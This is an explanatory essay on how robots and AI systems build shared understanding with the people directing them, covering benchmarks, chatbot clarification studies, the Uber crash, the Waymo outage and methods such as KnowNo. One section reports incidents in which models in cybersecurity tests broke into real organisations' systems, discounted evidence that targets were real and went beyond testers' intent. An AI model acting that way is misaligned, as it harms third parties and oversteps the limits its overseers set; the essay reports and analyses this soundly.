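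Psychologists distinguish between knowing whether another person can see an object, as with the wine glass behind the fruit bowl, and knowing how the scene is arranged from that person's position. Children learn the second skill later. In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral and colleagues (2025) showed AI models pictures of 144 scenes, each with a toy figure and a single object, and asked seven questions about each scene. The models were very good at recognising what was in the picture, worse at saying where things were, and worse still at describing the scene from the figure's position.

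*ViewSpatial-Bench* (2025) found the same pattern with questions about real scenes: models did better from the camera's viewpoint than from that of a person in the picture. Extra training on examples from several viewpoints raised their scores by almost half, so the weakness was due in good part to their earlier training. *OmniSpatial* (2025) compared models with people on questions about viewpoints and other kinds of spatial reasoning. People answered more than 90 percent correctly, while the best models at the time answered fewer than 60 percent correctly.

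Those models are several generations old, and general models have improved so fast that the scores are a poor guide to current ones. Unlike a model answering questions about a photograph, a robot that can locate the commander and tell which way the commander is facing can use ordinary geometry to work out the commander's left. Knowing when to use the commander's left is harder, because people sometimes say "left" from the listener's side to be helpful, and "left of the armchair" can mean the side where a person sitting in it would have their left arm.

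### Sorting things as people do

A robot that follows the order and knows whose left it is may still sort things into different kinds from its commander. Researchers often compare concepts with an odd-one-out task. They show three things, such as a cat, a dog and a spade, and ask which fits least well with the other two. Picking the spade implies that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair, without anyone having to define "similar".

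With enough answers, a computer can build a map of someone's concepts. It gives each object a list of numbers, multiplies two objects' lists together to get their similarity, and adjusts the numbers until the most similar pair is usually the one that people kept together. The numbers often have a recognisable meaning, such as how strongly an object is related to food or whether it is made of metal.

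*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with AI models instead of people. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 everyday objects from a language model that received the objects' names and another model that received pictures. These judgements covered a tiny share of the roughly one billion possible trios, but they were enough to build a stable 66-dimensional map for each model. The researchers could interpret most of the dimensions, and the maps grouped animals, food and vehicles much as people's do, although nobody had trained the models to make such judgements. We would expect this result from the argument about training on human text.

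Vision models that learned mainly from images do less well. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that people organise concepts in layers, from fine distinctions between dog breeds to broad ones such as living and non-living, and that vision models do not capture all the layers. A model may rate two terriers as alike and yet rate an animal as closer to an object of similar colour or texture than to another animal. "Clutter" and "things that could hurt a child" are also broad categories, whose members look nothing like each other.

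Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected much of this. They trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out answers, including how unsure people were. They then used it to generate a huge number of humanlike judgements about other images, and trained existing vision models on those. The retrained models' judgements matched people's more closely at every level. The models also performed better on unfamiliar images, so in this case making their concepts more human made them more capable.

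These maps give a commander only limited reassurance. They average the judgments of many people, who disagree with one another. For a typical trio, only about two thirds choose the most popular answer, compared with one third if they were guessing. A machine could therefore match the average well and still differ from its commander. The trios also consist of ordinary objects with no personal history, so they can't show how a robot would sort one family's bank letters. Guo and colleagues' results with the better vision-language model also suggest that the concepts a robot's software displays when answering questions may not guide its arm.

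### Concepts that people lack

Machines can also have useful concepts that no person has. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, was given the rules of chess but no human games. It learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that people might not know.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from inferior ones. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another network that didn't have it could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions. It was novel if it described AlphaZero's games better than it described games between strong human players.

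Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and some of it may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

The result still counts against Borgo's suspicion that human and machine views of the world could be largely incommunicable. The concepts came from a machine that had learned nothing from people, and people could learn at least part of them without anyone putting them into words. But this took a research team, a long search through the network and some of the best chess players alive, and chess has a clear test of whether a move is good. A household robot that had developed its own way of grouping the things on a dining table would have no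 such test to show its owner, who would only see it putting the plates in strange places.

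## Records from machines in everyday and professional use

The largest records of people giving orders to machines come from software, because the company that runs it already has every order and reply as text. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, searched such records for examples of grounding, such as questions and corrections. They used conversations with language models from WildChat, whose users shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they added conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

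### How often a chatbot asks

Shaikh and colleagues used a language model to label each message by its role in building understanding between the two sides. A user who writes "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" is repairing a misunderstanding. A question such as "Do you want a story or a plan to write one?" is a clarification. "Can you make it longer?" is a follow-up, which builds on an answer and implies that the asker understood it. The model's labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well on a small sample. The researchers had often disagreed at first about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups.

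The paper's best-known result is that language models were three times less likely than people to clarify and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. These figures compare the models with their own users, who clarified in 6 percent of their turns, while the models did so in 2 percent. But the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2 percent of their turns, so the models clarified about as often as people in the same role. The difference in roles explains less of the gap in follow-up requests, since users made only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did.

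Corrections are a better sign that something was missing. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with a language model, compared with 3 percent with a human assistant. The tasks differed, so this large gap isn't all due to the assistant. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. Giving extra is one way to deal with an unclear request, because the user can skip the parts that don't apply, but a robot clearing a table can't do it several ways and let its owner choose.

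Shaikh and colleagues used the WildChat records to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages. They trained a small language model to predict, from the opening message alone, whether a user would respond to a reply by building on it, correcting it, trying to clear up what someone meant, or doing none of these. They then picked the messages with the strongest prediction of each kind. For example, a user who writes only "I need to remove a heart" will probably have to correct whatever comes back. For each message, an assistant scores a point if it asks a clarifying question when the model predicted a correction or an attempt to clear up meaning, asks a follow-up question when it predicted the user would build on the reply, or just answers when it predicted none of these.

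The models averaged 23 percent, below the 33 percent expected from choosing at random. They correctly handled 96 percent of the messages that needed no question and 2 percent of those that needed one. About a quarter of the messages needed no question, so a model that never asked one would score about 25 percent, close to the models' average. A small model reached 54 percent when the researchers told it to ask whenever their predictor expected trouble. The test design helped it somewhat, because the same kind of predictor had chosen the test messages.

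The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so the scores are little evidence of how current ones behave. The answer key is also doubtful, because it depends on predictions of what users would do, and the predictor was only modestly better than guessing (it scored 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1). A model that responds to "What causes tailbone pain?" with a list of causes is marked wrong, though many people would be happy with the list. RIFTS is good evidence that these models hardly ever asked questions, but weaker evidence of how often they should have.

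### An agent that stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions).

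This doesn't contradict Shaikh and colleagues. "Twice as often" compares the agent with itself on easier work. A hypothetical agent that asked in 2 percent of simple tasks and 5 percent of hard ones would meet that description and could still ask less than its users do. The systems also differ, since Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, whereas WildChat records earlier models trained mainly to follow instructions. An agent about to change someone's files also has more reason to check than a chatbot whose answer the user can ignore.

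An agent that asks often can still miss a lot because, like the associate who sent Gary's slides without the handouts, it can ask only about the gaps it has detected. Only 13 percent of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In the largest group, 35 percent, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, so it had already noticed that there was a choice.

How often users step in to fill a gap can be roughly estimated from the records. New users interrupt in about 5 percent of turns, a turn being one stretch of work by the agent, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. If 32 percent of interruptions at every level of experience supply context or corrections, users do so in 2 to 3 percent of turns. Some of those corrections will concern technical mistakes, which can happen even when both sides understand the order perfectly. But the estimate also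 leaves out every misunderstanding that the user noticed too late or not at all. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a long session contains many turns in which a misunderstanding could occur.

Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newcomers. They seem to have switched from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. This suits software, which a programmer can test and usually undo. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Claude did the classifying in both samples, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. Watching is less suited to a household robot, which can do something irreversible, such as knocking over a wine glass, before anyone steps in.

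### The pedestrian who was never a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
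|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
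| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane. But every time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed not to be moving.

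The software gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. It could still have extended someone's observed movement to predict that they would cross elsewhere, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one, perhaps because of the bicycle.

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away, and a rough calculation from the software's braking limits gives a stopping distance of a little over 40 metres. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop in time. The software then delayed braking for another second, as its designers intended, in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. She had spent most of the previous five seconds looking down towards a phone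 that was streaming a television show.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes cross away from crosswalks, but the software lacked this knowledge. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing this way, and their training covered it. The fact is so obvious to human drivers that it hardly counts as knowledge. Anyone who assumed that the car understood it too would have had no reason to mention it.

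The gap in the software was one of several causes. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its decision to put one in each car instead of two. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and later tests suggested that this system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. This repair didn't require a better concept of a pedestrian, because a car can avoid something moving into its path without knowing what it is.

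### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Machines that request help can also run into trouble when too many do so at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

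According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

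Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, but invented figures show how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose twenty people can each answer a request in 30 seconds, or 40 a minute in total. At 35 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

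Asking was a sensible precaution for a single car at a single dark light, but hundreds of junctions went dark for the same reason, so the cars were in effect repeating the same question. Most people in San Francisco knew that the power was out, and a human driver who had heard the news would have expected the next light to be dark as well. Herbert Clark would call this shared knowledge communal common ground, and the cars lacked it. Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively.

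According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the driverless taxis were blocking each other, so one might have had to move before another could. Staff who handle each car separately may have trouble clearing the blockage, even if they answer every request correctly.

The requests may have been justified. Waymo says police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could ignore an officer's signal. Cars that ask less often will depend more on recognising these exceptions themselves.

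### When the commander's picture is false

Waymo's cars lacked information that the people around them had. In 2026, Anthropic reported a series of incidents in which operators gave its models their own mistaken understanding of the situation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests of how well AI models can break into computers. In each test, the operators told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve information from a fictional target. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, the models did have internet access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations.

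In July, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The operators had told the models that everything within reach was part of an exercise, and the models had treated it that way. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Designers make such tests look realistic on purpose, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that something had gone wrong.

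In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident, Anthropic changed its assessment. It concluded that the models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The most worrying case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed separate copies of the model, piece by piece, the computer output it had received during the incident. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said this about only 1 percent during the incident.

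That contrast is a little unfair to the model. The investigators asked the copies directly whether each piece was real, whereas the original was working on its task and did not address the question 27 percent of the time. The copies also saw the output without the operators' false statement, and a model with reason to trust its operators should need more evidence before disbelieving them.

Still, enough contrary evidence should eventually outweigh that trust. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation because its operators said so, then receives five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the systems are real. The odds that the systems are real rise from 1:99 to 243:99 (3⁵ = 243), a probability of about 71 percent. In practice, evidence is rarely so independent, particularly in tests built to look realistic, but Mythos 5 received far more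 than five pieces.

Other experiments suggest that the false belief was only part of the problem. The investigators restarted the model from points in the record and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. At one of these points, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it continued about as often as before. The only added evidence that made it stop was a message stating outright that the system was on the public internet. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, and 40 percent when it came three steps earlier.

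So Mythos 5 seems to have lacked some willingness to stop as well as some understanding. The case of Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to a plain misunderstanding of the order. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

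Anthropic also acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A commander who asks a robot whether it has understood could make the same mistake. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to do its own investigation, with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

Correcting the operators' statement might have prevented these incidents, but it would not have been enough in general. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 still went beyond what the testers intended in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

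The first set of incidents nevertheless shows an easily overlooked danger in the assumption. Raglan's order sent the Light Brigade into the wrong valley because Lucan didn't share his picture of the battlefield, whereas Anthropic's models did share their operators' picture, or at least acted on it, and the picture was wrong. Suppose an owner tells a robot, "The dog is at my sister's, so leave the back gate open," but the sister has already brought the dog home. A robot that fully adopts the owner's belief will take the dog in the garden for a neighbour's and leave the gate open. "Leave the gate open if there's no dog in the garden" would be a better order, because it lets the robot act on what it detects.

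### Learning the robot's view

A commander can also narrow the gap in understanding by learning what the robot can detect and do. The teams that ran NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had little choice but to learn this. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the teams couldn't steer by watching a live picture. They usually sent instructions for a day or more at a time, and almost everything they knew about a rover's surroundings came from the rover.

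The sociologist Janet Vertesi observed this work at length and described it in *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015). Team members used their own bodies to work out what a rover could do. They might turn their head and shoulders like its camera mast, or stretch out a forearm like its instrument arm. They also processed the same photograph in different ways for different purposes. Exaggerated colours could help a geologist tell two kinds of soil apart, while drive planners needed to see which slopes and rocks to avoid.

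Through these habits, the team asked what a hill was like for a machine with six wheels and cameras at a certain height, rather than making the usual assumption that the rover would see it as a person does. The owner of the cleaning robot does the same thing by getting down on the floor to find out what its scanner can reach. Vertesi's study can't show how many mistakes this prevented, because there was no second team that worked without it. It also took many highly trained people hours to agree on each plan, and nobody will give that much attention to an order to clear a table.

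Knowing the robot's viewpoint becomes less useful as the robot makes more of its own decisions. Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen studied this in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007). For two years, they observed scientists in the United States directing a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert as it searched for signs of life, as practice for missions to Mars.

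In a study of one rover project, when the rover had little autonomy, the scientists had trouble mostly because they lacked information about its situation, such as what surrounded it when it collected data. When it had more autonomy, their main difficulty was understanding why it had acted as it did. The people and equipment also changed, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference. It is a plausible explanation, though, because operators who give a rover a fixed list of instructions already know why it stopped, and a few photographs can show them where. When a rover chooses its own stops, photographs still show its location but not the reason it stopped, which is in its software.

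## Trials of methods that build shared understanding

Few owners will study a household robot as closely as the Mars teams studied their rovers, so researchers have tried to make the robot do more to build shared understanding. The robot can ask what an order means, explain where its world model differs from the commander's, check the assumptions behind the order, or calculate what the commander can see.

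### Deciding when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, so that it avoids mistakes without asking about everything. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability of being right, and the robot discards every option below a threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

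The method sets the threshold using practice orders for which someone has supplied the right action. Suppose the owner wants the right action to meet the threshold at least 80 percent of the time, and the model gave the right actions in nine practice orders probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The method multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8 to get 8, and takes the eighth-highest probability, 0.30, as the threshold. If a tenth order is of the same general kind, its right action is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and in eight of them it scores at least 0.30. Statisticians call this technique conformal prediction, and its guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

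When the robot reaches the flowers, the model gives 0.55 to leaving them and 0.35 to taking them to the kitchen, so both options remain and the robot asks. For the bank letters, the model gives 0.93 to recycling them and 0.04 to putting them on the desk. Only recycling remains, so the robot recycles them without asking. Even if this is wrong, it doesn't break the guarantee, which allows the right action to be excluded on one order in five. If several wrong options remain, the robot's question gives the person a chance to stop it, but if only one remains, the person gets no warning.

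Ren and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food to suit a person's tastes but knew only some of them. They set a target of completing 75 percent of tasks. The arm completed 74 percent, compared with 38 percent for a robot that never asked for help. But the arm needed help in 92 percent of its runs and at 58 percent of its steps. A simpler rule did about as well and needed help in every run. The researchers simulated the person, who always answered correctly.

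KnowNo also relies on a written list of everything in the scene. The wine glass behind the fruit bowl wouldn't be on that list, so none of the robot's options would mention it.

Later tests were less encouraging. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen orders that differ in one detail, such as whether the order says "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several. They tried KnowNo and two related methods with four language models that are now several generations old, the best of which were GPT-4 and Llama 3. The robot typically asked about everything or about nothing. Simply having the model label its own best guess "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better for finding the intended action.

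Ivanova and colleagues also distinguish between things a robot should ask about and things it should know. It should ask which mug someone wants, because preferences vary, but it should know to wash the vegetables for a salad without asking. Anyone who prefers them unwashed ought to say so. They cite earlier research in which clarifications made up about 4 percent of spontaneous conversation and 11 percent of exchanges where one person follows another's instructions.

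### Putting a price on mistakes

KnowNo treats all mistakes as equally bad. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, published in November, instead has the operator set a cost for each response to each kind of order:

| Response | Clear order | Ambiguous order | Impossible order | Unsafe order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A language model helps estimate the probability of each kind of order, and the robot picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an order is 90 percent likely to be clear and 10 percent likely to be ambiguous. Carrying it out has an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and asking has one of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot goes ahead. If the other 10 percent is instead the chance that the order is unsafe, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for carrying it out and 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for asking. The robot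 now asks, as a commander with heart medicine on the table would want, even though it is just as sure as before that the order is clear.

The hard part is getting probabilities reliable enough to use in the calculation. One common method is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the answers. But Derner's models gave the same answer all ten times for between 74 and 98 percent of the practice orders, so the count was a poor measure of how doubtful an order was. Derner therefore combined the count with the model's separate ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky each order was.

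On 441 household orders, the method's average penalty was 0.28 per order, compared with 0.83 when the models simply chose between acting, asking and refusing, and 0.57 when they chose after reading the table of penalties. Reading the table therefore helped the models, but using it in a few lines of arithmetic worked better. The method needs eleven answers from the model for each decision instead of one. It also carried out only 72 percent of clear orders straight away, compared with 92 percent for the plain prompt.

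Derner's method had a smaller advantage over KnowNo. A rule of KnowNo's type had a cost of 0.40 on the household orders, but the two were nearly equal in a factory cell and a delivery robot, settings that Derner's method had not been fitted to. Derner's method carried out none of the 142 unsafe orders, even when a scripted person insisted, but there was little room for improvement because the plain prompt had let through only one across all six versions of the models tested. All these tests used written descriptions of scenes, and no robot moved.

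Other researchers have studied what a robot should ask and when. A question that neatly divides the possibilities can still be hard to answer. Most people could say whether they want the blue glass, but few could say whether they want the one with the seven-centimetre rim. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, have the robot prefer questions that people can answer easily, since hard ones lead to wrong answers and then more questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a model to score the likely outcome of each behaviour against the instruction, and the robot asks when several would fit. Comparing outcomes should help the robot serve the purpose of an order. Moving the plates to the sideboard or to the chairs would clear the table, but plates on the chairs would be in the way when eight guests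 sit down.

All of these methods require the robot to register some uncertainty. *CLARA* (2026) reports that large vision-language models by default tend to overestimate how well they have understood a vague command, and often produce results far from what the person wanted. Prompting them to ask targeted questions brought the results closer, though this was shown with images and not yet with a moving robot. Questions also take someone's time to answer, and when many machines ask at once, the requests can form a queue, as they did with Waymo's taxis.

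### What questions do to the person who answers

Even a good question can have an unwelcome effect on the commander. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with the help of a chat assistant. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement printed on the screen. Language models had written the text of the recommendations in advance, and the researchers had checked it. In the lock example, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install the lock or have someone else do it. It then recommended a lock that fit the answer but would take two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week.

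People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39 percent. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76 percent compared with 61 percent), so the questions seem to have made them more willing to accept recommendations, whether correct or faulty.

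The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted the recommendation 60 percent of the time when the fault concerned one of those topics, compared with 43 percent when the fault was elsewhere. Suppose a robot asks whether the plates should go in the dishwasher or the sink. The owner says "dishwasher," stops thinking about the plates, and overlooks a hand-painted one that the dishwasher will ruin.

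Being asked questions also made people feel better understood. Those who had answered questions rated the assistant 5.4 out of 7 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 among those who hadn't, although two of its three recommendations had been wrong for everyone. They had some reason to feel understood, because the assistant had respected the preferences it asked about. Zheng and colleagues collected this rating only once, at the end, so we can't tell how well understood people felt after a particular wrong recommendation, but they measured confidence after every recommendation. Among people who had answered questions, confidence averaged 67 out of 100 when the fault concerned a topic they had discussed and 60 when it didn't.

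In the experiment with the robot Tiago, spoken confirmation made no reliable difference to whether people felt they shared an understanding. The most likely reason this differs from the result with the shoppers is that Tiago's mistakes were obvious, whereas the shoppers had to look for the assistant's. An owner who has gone upstairs would also have to look for the robot's mistakes, and might find this harder than the shoppers did because there is no recommendation to read.

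### Finding the fact that explains a surprise

Sometimes the robot understands the situation better than the commander, and its plan looks like a mistake to the commander. Model reconciliation means finding where a person's and a robot's world models differ and explaining just enough to remove the difference that matters. Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues formally defined it in 2017.

The robot has a world model, M<sub>R</sub>, and an estimate of the person's model, M<sub>H</sub>. The robot's plan for reaching the goal is optimal in M<sub>R</sub> but not in M<sub>H</sub>, so it surprises the person. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, taken from the differences between the two models, that makes the plan optimal in M<sub>H</sub> + E as well. The robot looks for the smallest such set.

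Suppose the owner sees the robot carrying plates to the kitchen, which takes ten minutes. Stacking them on the sideboard would take four. The robot knows three things that the owner doesn't: the hall light is off, the dishwasher has finished, and the sideboard is full of desserts. If the owner learned only about the light or the dishwasher, the sideboard would still look like the better plan. Learning about the desserts would show the owner that the kitchen is the best choice, so the robot should say only that the sideboard is full.

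This method corrects the commander's understanding of the situation, which the other methods mostly leave unchanged. But the robot needs a good estimate of what the commander believes, and the method moves the commander towards the robot's model even when that model is wrong.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, published in January, address both problems. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. It doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs, because the user's question reveals the relevant one. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that there is a greenish cup and that the robot knows about it. A language model compares the question with the robot's records and looks for one of four kinds of divergence:

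| | In general | In the present scene |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The robot has no record of pineapples | It knows what mugs are but hasn't detected the purple one |
| Actions | Nobody has trained it to cut apples | It can pour, but believes it isn't holding the bottle |

The robot can also raise a false alarm when it could have done the task. After the explanation, the user can object, for example by saying "But the microwave is open!", and the robot changes its records. Such corrections work only for the right-hand column, since teaching the robot a new object or skill usually takes an expert.

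Besch and colleagues ran 40 test conversations three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. The simulated robot correctly explained every case of an undetected object, but only 79 percent of the cases in which an action required something else to happen first. Many of the failures occurred because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, "bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. These wrong explanations revealed that two parts of the robot had different concepts of the cabinet. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised the score to 92 percent.

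One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers. Their grades agreed closely, but the same language model had produced the answers. No users took part, so the trial can't show whether the explanations would help anyone. A vision-language model that had only the camera picture and a general description of the robot did considerably worse, which suggests that a good explanation has to come from the robot's own records.

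Corrections from users can also give the robot false beliefs. When a user and the robot disagree about whether the microwave is open, the robot accepts what the user says, even if the user is mistaken. Anthropic's operators similarly gave their models a false belief when they told them that real systems were part of a simulation.

### Leaving out what the person already knows

A true explanation can still be useless. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that helps bake a birthday cake and then puts it on the patio. If the owner asks why, "Because the cake has to stay cool" is correct, but the owner already knows that and wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge or the hall. One owner might not have realised that the cake is too big for the fridge, while another might know this but not that it is cold outside.

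They propose that the robot keep a record of how likely the owner is to share each fact and rule it uses. A fact gets three stars if the owner told the robot about it, two if the robot knows that the owner has perceived it, and one if the owner has gone along with it before. When the owner asks for an explanation, the robot mentions whichever fact or rule behind its decision has the fewest stars. The owner told the robot to keep the cake for later, has been in the warm kitchen and has seen food go elsewhere when the fridge was full. The robot has no evidence that the owner knows the temperature on the patio, so it mentions that.

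Of the methods here, this one deals most directly with the fifth part of the assumption, each side's knowledge of what the other knows. When the guest's message about arriving early came in, such a robot would have had no evidence that the owner had received it too. (The robot in the story did try to tell the owner, but a message would have been quicker than the stairs.)

Spillner and colleagues present a design but no experiment. The one-star rule looks like a weakness because it counts a lack of objection as a sign of agreement. Suppose the robot recycles a letter from the bank and the owner says nothing because they haven't noticed it is missing. The robot's rule that opened letters are rubbish then gains a star, which makes the robot less likely to mention that rule the next time it explains itself.

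### Checking what the order takes for granted

Explanations come after someone is surprised, which is too late to prevent damage such as a broken glass. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that looks for problems before the robot moves. A language model reads the order and a summary of what the robot has detected, then lists the order's assumptions and the evidence that would confirm them. The robot gathers the evidence, and the model drops any suspected problem that the evidence doesn't support.

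A person who says "I'm thirsty. Pass me the water" assumes there is water in the cup. If the cup is opaque, the robot can lift it to check. When the cup is too light, the robot says there isn't enough water left and offers to add some.

Zhang and colleagues define a mismatch as a condition that the order depends on, that the person takes to be true, and that the robot can't confirm. They sort mismatches into five types:

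- The order defeats its own purpose or creates a hazard, such as using water on a fire near live electricity.
- The action is physically impossible or unsafe, such as putting a large toy into a small cup.
- An earlier step is missing, such as picking up the toy before putting it on a shelf.
- The action breaks a social rule, such as entering a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door.
- Two people want different things, such as a parent who wants the television off and a child who wants it on.

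In 50 trials based on ten scenes, the system chose the same type of mismatch as human judges 88 percent of the time. The figure was 46 percent for a language model without the checks and 54 percent for a system that considered only whether the action was possible. The full system did worst on conflicts between people, where it responded as expected in 6 of 10 trials.

The researchers also tested what happened without information from connected devices, such as a smart light that reports whether it is on. In six scenes that depended on such information, accuracy fell from 58 out of 60 to 10 out of 60. The design almost guaranteed a fall this large, since nobody can tell that a light is off from the words "Turn off the light". The researchers supplied the information as text rather than connecting real devices. Nearly all the scenes contained a mismatch, so the trials provide little evidence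 about false alarms. Frequent false alarms would soon annoy a household if the robot checked every order for five kinds of problem.

Still, this approach has an advantage over having the robot ask when in doubt, because the check happens even when the robot is confident. An army readback, by contrast, tests only whether the receiver has the right words.

### Working out what the commander can see

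A robot can also consider which objects the speaker can see, which Keysar's listeners often failed to do with the candles. Greg Trafton and colleagues described an early robot of this kind in 2005, after studying how astronauts took one another's viewpoint while training to work together. In one test, a person asked the robot to go to "the cone". The robot could see two cones, but one was hidden from the person. The robot worked out which cone the person could see and went to it.

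The basic calculation requires a map of the room and the position of the person's eyes. The robot draws a straight line from the eyes to each object, and if the line hits something solid first, the person can't see the object. A robot doing this would have left the hidden candle alone.

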